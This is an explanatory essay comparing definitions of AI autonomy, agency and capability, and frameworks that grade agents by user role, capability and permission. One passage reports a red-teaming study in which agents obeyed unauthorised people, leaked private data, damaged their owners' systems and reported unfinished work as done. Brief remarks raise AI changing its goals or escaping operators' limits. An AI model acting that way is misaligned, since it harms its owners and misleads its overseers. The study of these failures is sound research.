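# Is autonomy a category of AI or a threshold of capability?

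## What do autonomy, intelligence and agency mean here, and what is disputed?

In artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each action. A home thermostat has some autonomy, as do a driverless taxi and a program that spends an afternoon repairing software while its user is in meetings. Researchers and lawmakers broadly agree that autonomy matters, but they disagree about where it belongs in a classification of AI. The dispute concerns both the machines themselves and the definitions of terms. Some regard autonomous agents as a separate class of AI. Others regard autonomy as a scale and think designers can choose any level for a system, however capable it is. Still others hold that autonomy becomes a different thing once a machine performs as well as people do.

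### The working vocabulary

*AI system* is the widest term. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, began work on a definition in 2018 and revised it in 2023. The definition covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. The OECD's *What is AI?* acknowledges that no clear line divides AI from other software. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording for its definition, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

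An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reacting to the results. In current products the core is usually a language model, and software called a scaffold runs the model in a loop and connects it to the tools. People use the term inconsistently, however. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and finds that it persists at the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the outcome. Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which emphasizes who controls the steps. A fixed script that files the same report every Monday might meet OpenAI's definition, read generously, but it would not meet Anthropic's. Users are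 confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

*Agency* is defined even more loosely, and some writers use it as a synonym for autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which depends partly on whether it habitually seeks approval, from its agency, which depends partly on its power to change its environment through tools. A redesign can therefore raise one and lower the other. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives one of the broadest definitions, counting anything that serves a purpose as an agent, including a cup while someone is using it to hold coffee.

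*Capability* means how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of what its owner allows it to do, and *generality* means the breadth of tasks it can perform. In everyday use, "intelligence" covers both, which causes confusion about systems such as chess programs that are highly capable but have almost no generality. "Human level" is also unclear unless someone specifies which people and which tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an attempt by Morris and colleagues to do this by grading systems against skilled adults. In their scheme, a general system is "competent" when it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks and "superhuman" when it outperforms everyone.

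Finally, *permission* is what a deployed system may do without human approval, including the tools and accounts it can use. A system's permissions may not match its capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a system with broad permissions that performs badly on long tasks and a highly capable one that works under close supervision.

### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" for different properties, as Totschnig explains in *Fully autonomous AI*. When engineers call a self-driving car autonomous, they mean that it can choose the right manoeuvre in situations nobody scripted. The car does not choose its purpose, which is to travel safely and efficiently from one place to another. Philosophers, following Kant, have usually meant something stronger, which is the ability to "give oneself the law", or decide for oneself what to aim at.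 Totschnig's example is an agent that chooses to pursue knowledge or justice.

*Operational autonomy* is acting without human involvement toward goals that someone else has set. *Goal autonomy* is setting or revising one's own goals. Lawmakers mostly mean operational autonomy. The AI Act's explanation of the term, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and does not mention where goals come from. From here on, "autonomy" alone means operational autonomy.

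Others have made much the same distinction using different terms. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished executive from motivational autonomy. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls autonomy in choosing means "weak" and autonomy in choosing ends "strong", and treats them as two parts of one continuum.

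The boundary between operational autonomy and goal autonomy is less clear than the labels suggest. Luck and d'Inverno call an agent autonomous only if it generates its own goals from what they call motivations. Their example is a factory robot with a drive to fit tyres, a "hunger" for electric power and a drive to avoid breakdowns. When its battery runs low, it drops the tyre and adopts the new goal of recharging. This robot is potentially autonomous by their definition. It is not autonomous by Totschnig's definition if its designers fixed those drives permanently, because that definition excludes agents with a predetermined and unchangeable purpose. Whether a goal counts as the system's own depends on how far back one traces the reasons for it. The OECD holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a human, even when the system develops sub-objectives that nobody wrote down. Few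 people would call an agent self-governing because it set itself the sub-goal of writing a test before repairing a bug.

Two other uses of "autonomy" are common enough to cause confusion. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook ties autonomy to learning. In the passage quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own observations. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) calls an agent "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on that person's behalf, and "autonomous" if no one does, wherever its goals came from. By this definition, a program that plays games against itself is autonomous, but a coding agent working for a developer is not, however many hours it runs alone.

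It is easy to confuse these senses. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) borrow a three-level scale from Bernard Zeigler's work on intelligent control. A system at the first level achieves set objectives, at the second it adapts to a changing environment, and at the third it develops its own objectives. This puts operational autonomy and goal autonomy on the same scale, which suggests that a machine that needs less supervision is already partway to choosing its own goals. Their case for an existential threat relies on both kinds of autonomy. They cite AI systems that modify the goals people gave them, and autonomous weapons, which they consider dangerous enough at the second level. Both dangers may be real, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the problem by treating the generation of new goals as part of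 a separate property, goal complexity. Their scheme allows for a system that works wholly unsupervised but never chooses its own goals.

### Franklin and Graesser's thermostat

The best-known attempt to define an autonomous agent dates from the first wave of software agents in the 1990s. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) sought to separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", with its actions affecting what it will sense later. A designer may have built in this agenda, so the definition concerns operational autonomy and does not require goal-setting autonomy.

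A payroll program fails the test for two reasons. Its output does not normally change what it reads next, and it runs once and then stays idle until someone calls it. A spell checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as the user types might well pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room.

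A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent, because it senses the temperature, switches the heating, and so changes the temperature it senses next. They anticipated this and accepted it, placing the thermostat at the low end of the class, with a sense or two and a single action, and people at the high end. They also granted that the definition would fail in borderline cases, because real-world concepts have fuzzy edges, and that the class was too large to be of much use until someone divided it by further properties such as learning, planning or mobility. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, which matters most for the present dispute.

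### Four systems compared

The gap between autonomy and intelligence is easiest to see in familiar machines.

| System | What it can do | What it does with nobody involved | Where its goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One trivial task | Runs the heating all winter | The householder sets a temperature |
| Chess engine | Plays chess better than any person, and does nothing else | Chooses every move in a game that someone else starts | Its programmers made winning the aim |
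| Chatbot without tools | Answers questions on most subjects | Writes one reply, then waits | The user asks |
| Coding agent | Writes, runs and repairs software | Works through many steps until it finishes or needs a permission | The user assigns a task |

The thermostat is the least intelligent of the four systems but runs the longest without human attention. The chatbot can handle a far wider range of tasks than the chess engine, but a person has to start every turn and decide what to do with the answer. None of the four has goal autonomy in Totschnig's sense.

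Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found a similar pattern when they rated four real systems. The Waymo driverless car rated highest on autonomy but below both language models on generality. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, received the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model that can work in many fields. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and both language models are now old. Even rough ratings show that autonomy and generality need not increase together, though they don't settle whether the two tend to do so in practice.

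The chatbot and the coding agent may even contain the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools. A statement about a model's autonomy is therefore incomplete unless it mentions the deployment.

### The three views

On the *subclass view*, autonomous agents are a distinct class of AI systems, and any given system is either in it or not. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification framework for agents, defines them this way. It requires a system built around a language model that keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps toward a user's goal, uses outside tools, and can act without approval at every step. This excludes chatbots, which lack tools and lasting state, and conventional automation, which has no language model. Luck and d'Inverno also define a sharply bounded class, the innermost of three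 nested sets (objects, agents, autonomous agents), but their criterion is self-generated goals, so their class and the one in *ASTELD* could have quite different members. Public bodies have proposed definitions too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests the technical accuracy of those from Singapore, New Zealand and the UK's data-protection regulator, among others, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* maps the features people most often ascribe to AI agents onto the OECD's older definition of an AI system.

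On the *separate-scale view*, autonomy is a matter of degree, and designers or operators can set it independently of capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment. An owner could let a weak system act freely or make a highly capable one ask before every step. Several authors with this view have proposed numbered levels, often modelled on the grades used for self-driving cars.

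The *threshold view* holds that autonomy changes in kind, and needs different treatment, once capability reaches or passes human level. It appears more often in arguments about the future than as a formal definition. Totschnig comes close to it in claiming that a general AI, one that develops an understanding of the world and of itself as people do, may change its final goal. Most writers on long-term AI risk have denied this, arguing that giving up a goal is a poor way to achieve it. Totschnig argues only that the possibility remains open, and does not suggest that anyone can build such a system today. Adewumi and colleagues also consider superintelligence, but they draw the line at self-made objectives without responsible human oversight, rather than at a level of skill. Wheeler's *Autonomy* (2020) starts from the same fear, a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge from ours,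 then turns to a different class of AI system as arguably the more pressing concern.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they partly answer different questions: which systems count as autonomous agents, what determines how much autonomy a system has, and whether some level of ability changes what that autonomy amounts to. *ASTELD* combines two of the answers by using a yes-or-no test to decide which systems count and then placing those systems on a graded scale. A regulator could add the third by applying extra duties only to agents that match specialists in a named field. The positions still conflict in two places. Someone who thinks autonomy is continuous will regard any class boundary as a convenience, while a subclass theorist will see a real difference. And if a sufficiently capable system could get round the limits its operators set, they could no longer choose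 its autonomy independently of its capability.

The choice of label matters in practice because it can determine which systems a rule covers and when a duty begins. Suppose a retailer runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions. In spring, the firm connects it to the payment system so that it can prepare refunds for a clerk to approve. In summer, the firm stops requiring the clerk's approval. In autumn, it installs a new model that handles complaints better than its experienced staff. A duty that applies to all tool-using agents could start in spring, one that depends on the degree of autonomy could start in summer, and one that depends on human-level performance could start in autumn. The definition of the class matters just as much. A law on "autonomous agents" would cover thermostats if it adopted Franklin and Graesser's definition, but if it required goal autonomy in Totschnig's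 sense, it would not cover the refund system at any of these stages.

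## Are autonomous agents a distinct class of AI system?

The best argument for treating autonomous agents as a separate class is that they are engineered differently. A program that carries out tasks can run on the same language model as one that answers questions, but the software around the model works differently, and anyone who can read the code can check the difference.

### From a single response to a loop

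Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a kettle arrived broken. In the simplest design, the software passes the message to a language model along with standing instructions called the system prompt. The model generates a reply, the software displays it, and the process ends. Even if the reply reads "I have refunded you", the customer has no refund, because the model has only produced text.

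Tools change what the software does with that text. The developer describes some functions in the prompt, say one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund, and the scaffold then runs a loop:

1. The model writes a request in a fixed format to look up the order.
2. The scaffold recognises the format and queries the shop's database. The model never touches the database itself.
3. The scaffold adds the result to the text that the model will read next.
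4. The model runs again on the longer text and writes a new request, this time for a refund.
5. The scaffold issues the refund and adds the confirmation. The model runs a third time and writes a message to the customer with no request in it, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop.

Engineers often call this pattern ReAct, for "reason, act, observe". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, and notes that developers commonly add other stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds. The important addition is feedback. If the database has no such order, the model's next output can be a question to the customer instead of a refund, even though no programmer wrote that branch.

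### Osmond and Jego's structural claim

In *Mind the Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego base their classification on this loop. They compare eleven definitions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers. The definitions come from sources as varied as the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, an academic working paper on AI and treaties, and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Osmond and Jego find fault with every definition and sort the recurring faults into four kinds.

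One is anthropomorphism, or crediting software with judgement and deliberation. They worry that regulators will try to govern a machine's "judgement calls" instead of checking which databases it can reach. That seems right, but they go too far in claiming that the system prompt and the tool permissions strictly bound what an agent does. They dismiss the treaty paper's proposal that a model reason about the legality of an action before taking it, on the grounds that this is prompt engineering and not a structural constraint. By the same reasoning, the tool permissions can bound what an agent does, but the system prompt can only influence it.

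Osmond and Jego also object to reserving the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together, as the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report both do. They call this error architectural conflation. They argue that a single model running in a loop with write access to a live database can do serious damage, whereas a group of models that only exchange messages may do very little.

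Osmond and Jego also object to what they call the learning-and-memory myth. Guidance from the New South Wales government describes agents as learning continuously. In a standard deployment, the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, and the scaffold stores old text and feeds it back into the prompt. They conclude that a rule requiring fresh certification whenever an agent "learns" would respond to a change that never happened. They are right that the weights stay the same, but an agent reading six months of accumulated notes may behave differently from the one a regulator tested.

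The remaining error matters most for classification. Several instruments, including the AI Act, describe AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, which Osmond and Jego call a fallacy. In their view, a chatbot becomes an agent, a different kind of system, only when a developer builds the loop, not when people are gradually removed from the process.

They illustrate the point with two systems. A state-of-the-art model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is "highly agentic". They are criticizing the G7 governments, whose guiding principles single out the most advanced models for scrutiny. The contrast works well against that approach, since the small model could delete a customer's records by mistake, while the large one could not change any records unless somebody acted on its text. It is weaker evidence that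 autonomy has no degrees, because it compares two extremes and "highly agentic" itself implies degrees.

### Hard cases

A program might read each incoming email, use a language model to label it as a complaint, a refund request or spam, and then follow a script that pays any refund request under £20. The model runs once per email and gets no feedback on the result, so there is no agent loop. Anthropic would call this a workflow because code written in advance determines the steps, although it classes both workflows and agents as "agentic systems". The blog post *Workflow vs. Agent* adds that many real systems mix scripted steps with steps that the model chooses.

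The refund script moves money with nobody involved. In the same passage where they reject levels, Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the execution of a function. The script is autonomous by that definition, which is awkward for them because they also use the loop as a test, and a system can pass one test and fail the other.

The class of autonomous agents should include only systems that run in a loop where the model chooses the next step and the scaffold carries it out through tools. A loop alone is not enough, because a system can loop without changing anything outside itself. In one workflow that Anthropic describes, for example, one model repeatedly drafts a text, such as a literary translation, and a second criticises each draft.

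A coding agent that asks its user before running each command has the loop, so it belongs to the structural class, but its confirmation step means it is not autonomous by Osmond and Jego's definition. If the user then gives blanket approval for reading files, later for editing them, and finally for everything except deletion, the share of actions that run without a confirmation request keeps rising while the architecture stays the same. That change is hard to describe except as one of degree. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition of agentic AI refers to "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

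The limit on the number of rounds raises a similar problem. With a limit of one, the model can request a single action but never receives the result. With a limit of two, it can respond to the result of its first action. With a limit of five hundred, it might run for hours. The first round makes a qualitative difference because the model's text begins to cause effects, and the second does because the model begins to respond to those effects. Each later round adds more of the same. The structural argument therefore supports a yes-or-no condition for entering the class, but it does not show that autonomy is all-or-nothing among the systems inside.

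A chatbot and a coding agent can contain the same model, so the scaffold also determines whether a system built on a given model belongs to the class. The class therefore contains deployed systems, not models. This is only a weak objection to treating agents as a class, since the same engine can drive a pump or a truck, and trucks are still a class of vehicle. Osmond and Jego point out that it matters for responsibility, because a business that takes a freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a customer database has transformed what the system can do, even though another company built the model.

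Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, warns against relying on architecture alone, because one of two systems with similar designs can be an agent while the other is not, depending on how their developers implemented them. Bent requires an agent, at minimum, to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the state of its environment between interactions. Language models with tools are an edge case on this account. An assistant that runs ten web searches and then writes an answer uses tools in a loop, but it changes little in its environment and could fail the first requirement.

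### The "Level 3" safe harbour

Osmond and Jego use levels themselves. They complain that regulators who define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems create a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents, which the rules then do not cover. They do not say which scale they mean, and none of the eleven definitions they quote uses those numbers. Their only explanation is a short description of a Level 3 agent as a single model that plans and executes several steps without persistence.

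The complaint holds without the numbers. A rule that covers only teams of agents would miss a single agent with the same tools, which would be a serious gap. But the slip shows that Osmond and Jego needed some way of ranking agents to explain which ones the rules would miss, and a yes-or-no class does not provide one.

### Does the class lie within AI?

On older definitions, autonomous agents are not a subclass of AI systems, because some of them are not AI systems. Franklin and Graesser's definition covers thermostats, bacteria and school teachers. Their taxonomy first divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones, and it places computer viruses among the software agents. Agents in this sense only partly overlap with AI, since a thermostat isn't AI in any useful sense and a program that labels photographs isn't an agent.

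A loop is not enough to define autonomous agents as a class of AI system, because a thermostat has one too. A coding agent is an AI system because of the model inside its loop. A definition that requires a language model therefore identifies a subclass of AI systems, but only by stipulation, and it excludes robots that operate autonomously without one.

Bent draws the line differently and counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent. The vacuum scores at the lowest level for its goals and its interaction with its environment, and at the intermediate level for autonomy, because it can run for long periods and find its way back to the charger. Bent excludes older expert systems, which apply fixed rules, partly because they cannot learn. The vacuum cannot learn either, so the boundary is not entirely consistent even within this scheme.

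Russell and Norvig's textbook, in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, presents the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. On that reading, anyone assessing a proposed class of systems should ask what it would be used for.

### How far do the definitions agree?

Definitions of agents agree fairly well on which features matter, but much less on which are essential. Lassiter and Bent, in their compendium of agent definitions and measures, organise the field under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Most definitions combine some of these features in different ways and often add others. One 2026 textbook that Lassiter and Bent quote includes network optimization among an agent's abilities, while an article from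 the same year includes communication with other agents.

Sources disagree even on whether an agent must be autonomous. Lassiter and Bent cite work from 1992 for the view that, historically, an agent did not have to pursue goals independently. But Bent's earlier paper cites a 1999 textbook for the view that the central role of autonomy was the only point of general agreement.

The four autonomy scales in the compendium measure different things:

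| Scale | What it grades | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the system performs without oversight | All tasks, with no oversight or control |
| Morris and colleagues | The role of the AI in working with a person | "AI as an agent", meaning fully autonomous AI |
| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | The user only observes |
| OECD | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | The system acts with no human involvement |

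Morris and colleagues use "agent" only for the highest level of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent note that this departs from the word's historical meaning and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. So a system that counts as an agent under one scheme can fall two levels short under another.

Usage elsewhere is even looser. Bent cites two papers from the same AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn games such as hide and seek by trial and error. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reports that product descriptions are often ambiguous, and that some leave open whether a system that only answers prompts would count as an agent.

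Because people disagree about what "AI agent" means, a lawmaker who uses the term without defining it cannot rely on a settled meaning. Autonomous agents may still be a real class, just as fish existed while people disagreed about what counted as one.

### A framework without a class boundary

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) draws no boundary between agents and other systems. It rates any system, from a rule-based program to an agent, on eight dimensions using a scale of 0 to 5, and plots the result on a radar chart. One worked example covers four versions of CLARA, an automated assistant that phones patients, for instance to check for complications after surgery. The first follows a script, the second runs on a single language model, the third combines language models with fixed rules, and the fourth uses several agents with tools for ordering tests, booking scans and prescribing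 medicine.

| Dimension | CLARA 1: script | CLARA 2: one model | CLARA 3: models and rules | CLARA 4: agents with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from explicit specification | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Breadth of tasks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Depth of tasks | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Diversity of environment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pace of change in environment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
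| Independence from intervention | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These scores give some support for a structural break. Diversity of the environment stays at 1 for three versions and jumps to 4 when CLARA gets tools, because it then deals with other systems, other staff and further clinical guidelines as well as the patient on the line. The two dimensions that concern human involvement do not show this jump. The scripted version already scores 4 on independence from intervention, since no clinician takes part in the call. Independence from oversight falls in the agentic version, which clinicians must monitor more closely because it does more.

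These scores show that Osmond and Jego were right that an agent is not just a chatbot with fewer people watching. But the scores also weaken their position, because if the agentic version works under closer supervision than the script, then agentic architecture and autonomy are separate properties, and a test for agentic architecture will not measure autonomy.

The scores are judgments about systems from the researchers' own development work, so they are weak evidence. At least one looks wrong. CLARA 4 gets the maximum score for independence from intervention, which is meant for systems that need no human intervention, but a clinician has to sign off on the tasks that follow the call.

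Porter and colleagues also criticise levels of autonomy, but they accept that autonomy comes in degrees and object only to combining several properties into one number. For example, a Level 3 car in one scheme relies on a human as a fallback, while a Level 3 ship in another does not. They propose using more scales, whereas Osmond and Jego propose replacing the scale with a category.

### Can the law live with a vague class?

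A lawyer might reply that these borderline cases matter little, because the law has always worked with vague categories. In an 1897 judgment quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Lord Herschell complained that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent". He meant people who act on behalf of others, and courts have kept applying the law of agency since. They also apply standards such as "reasonable care" without defining them precisely, and settle difficult cases one at a time.

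Replacing a class with a scale would not remove the vagueness. Some of the sixteen people who tested Porter and colleagues' framework found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels. A British minister told Parliament that the car industry's numbered levels of driving automation were too imprecise for technical standards, although some US states have written them into legislation.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfectly sharp boundary, but it does not answer Osmond and Jego's main objection, that definitions pick out the wrong feature. A law that covered only systems with two or more cooperating agents would have a clear boundary but would still miss the single agent with access to the database. Vagueness is also a bigger problem when a duty applies before a system goes into use. A court can decide years later whether the £20 refund script was an agent, but its developer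 needs to know before switching it on.

Osmond and Jego want regulators to focus on the mechanisms that control what a system can do, such as tool permissions and access controls. Lawmakers who did that might not need a separate class for agents. For example, a duty to log every change that software makes to a customer's account without human approval would apply to both the refund script and the looping agent, so nobody would have to decide which of them was an agent.

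## Is autonomy a setting that designers choose, separate from capability?

A developer can add an approval step to an agent, or remove one, without changing the model. This is the basis for treating autonomy as a separate scale from capability, as Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang do in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They argue that after choosing a model, its tools and the environment it will work in, a developer still has to decide how much the user takes part.

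### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role left to its user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that researches an economic question, keeping its model, tools and computer the same at every level. As another example, suppose a travel-booking agent has a web browser, the user's calendar and a saved payment card, and the user needs to get to a conference in Lisbon for under £600.

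| Level and role | How the trip gets booked | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the trip and looks for flights. The agent compares fares or fills in a form on request. | Full control. The agent takes no action that the user has not requested or approved. |
| 2. Collaborator | The two draft a plan together. The agent looks for flights while the user picks a hotel. | The user can edit the agent's work or take over any part of it at any time. |
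| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks whether an early flight matters more than a cheap one. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent picks the flight and hotel, then stops for a yes before it pays. | The user decides beforehand which actions need approval, and helps when the agent is stuck. |
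| 5. Observer | The agent books everything. | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The same model could operate at all five levels in the table, because only the scaffold, instructions and interface change. Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. At level 3, the agent asks what the user wants from a hotel, while at level 4 it picks one and asks the user to approve or reject it.

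A higher level does not mean a better product. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The level alone also does not measure risk. They point out that an agent that needs only one click from its user to start earning money is about as risky as one that earns money with nobody involved.

### Certifying a level

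Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, so a travel-booking agent that gained access to the user's bank account would need a new one.

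Their suggested test, an "assisted evaluation", fits this purpose badly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it scores above a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the testers try again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. Its level matches the least help it needed to pass.

Suppose two AI travel agents both book and pay without asking anyone. The one with a strong model passes the test alone and gets level 5. The one with a weak model passes only when a person plans the route with it, so it gets level 2, although in real use it would spend the user's money unsupervised. A certifying body would want to catch an agent like this. But the test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on capability, whereas a certificate should limit how much freedom the agent has.

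### Capability as a ceiling

Other frameworks separate autonomy from capability but allow some connection between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from generality, goal complexity and efficacy (a system's power to change its surroundings). But their autonomy levels describe what a system *can* do. At level 3, for instance, it can do most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. A system could therefore move up the scale because someone removed an approval step or installed a better model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept this, and note that stronger reasoning may increase autonomy by letting an agent get past obstacles without human guidance.

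In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil avoid that ambiguity by using two scales. Their framework is for staff who decide whether an agent can go into service. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. That rating sets the highest level of autonomy the company may permit, from A1 to A5.

| Capability | Highest permitted autonomy |
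|---|---|
| C1: returns a result when called | A1: performs single tasks when a person calls it |
| C2: reasons well enough to advise | A2: recommends, while people carry out every action |
| C3: plans and uses tools for a task that people define | A3: acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit mistakes |
| C4: works out a whole workflow from a goal | A4: pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
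| C5: runs an operation and adapts over long periods | A5: makes its own decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

The reviewers then consider what could go wrong, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be responsible for it. Based on this, they choose a level at or below the ceiling. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

Both of the company's worked examples run one level below their ceiling. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It rates C4 because it can detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair from a single request, but it runs at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the part is down the well. These examples are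 evidence that a company can run a system below its ability. They are weaker evidence for Zheng and colleagues' claim that the framework manages risk effectively, because the paper doesn't compare incidents with and without it.

The cap that Zheng and colleagues adopt preserves only part of the independence between autonomy and capability that Feng and colleagues claim. Designers can choose any level of autonomy up to the system's capability rating, but none above it. When a better model raises that rating, it permits a higher level of autonomy, though designers don't have to use it. The cap is also partly true by definition, because the top capability level already describes a system that can run entire operations independently.

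The table fits simple machines poorly. A thermostat cannot plan or advise, so it would rate C1 at best and could act only when a person called on it, yet thermostats run unattended all winter. Zheng and colleagues sensibly say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, but this is hard to reconcile with their table.

### Powers beyond competence

People have to enforce the cap, since nothing in the technology stops an owner from ignoring it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) showed what can happen when owners ignore it. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with language models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent had email, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite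 their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using them and trying to break them.

The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, damaged their owners' systems and reported work as finished when it was not. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, not estimating how often agents fail. They describe the underlying problem using Reuth Mirsky's scale, which numbers its levels differently from that of Feng and colleagues. On Mirsky's scale, a level 2 system can carry out well-defined sub-tasks, and a level 3 system also recognises when a situation is beyond it and hands over to a person. The agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software, but had only the understanding of a level 2 system.

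Shapira and colleagues agree with Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design decision separable from capability. Their study supports this in one respect, because owners could grant agents more power than the agents could handle. It gives less support to the idea that giving agents autonomy is enough to make them use it. The agents had timers and scheduled jobs that would have let them work unprompted, but they rarely used these on their own initiative. They kept asking for instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously, and people started most of the actions in the study. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, though the pattern continued after repairs.

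So the owners got rather little autonomy from their agents despite granting a great deal of permission. A designer can always lower an agent's autonomy by adding stops, but removing them raises it only if the system will keep going when nobody prompts it.

### What an agent can reach

Much of the damage in that study was possible because the agents could change things that were hard to restore. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate this ability separately from autonomy. They borrow the five user roles for autonomy and add five levels of "agency," meaning what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level, the system works only with text that someone supplies. At higher levels it can use safe local tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo, and finally make changes that are hard to undo.

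For the travel agent, checking live fares is level 3, placing a free hold on a seat is level 4, and buying a non-refundable ticket is level 5. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action and leave it out of the autonomy scale, because the ticket is non-refundable no matter who approved it. An agent that only watches fares could run unsupervised for months and do little harm.

They also argue that the two scales constrain each other in practice. The more independently an agent works, the fewer chances people have to catch its mistakes, so its reach should shrink unless the model is reliable enough. Their diagram of this trade-off isn't based on measurements, but one of their examples illustrates it. A public body built a system that reads incoming documents and emails them to the responsible office. At first, an employee confirmed each dispatch. As the classifier became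 more accurate, the designers removed that step and had the system refer only doubtful cases to a person.

People gave the system more autonomy because its classifier had become more accurate. The improvement did not make the system more autonomous by itself. This is compatible with autonomy being a setting, but capability can influence which setting designers choose.

### Who can revoke the agent's authority?

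Ferreira defines an autonomous agent as one over which nobody holds a revocable mandate, so he or she would not count any row of the travel table as autonomous. Telling an agent to "take care of my travel" creates a mandate, which the agent has to translate into standing goals, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and perhaps a preference for punctual airlines. As long as the traveller can withdraw the mandate, the agent is delegated, even at level 5. A self-driving car is also delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

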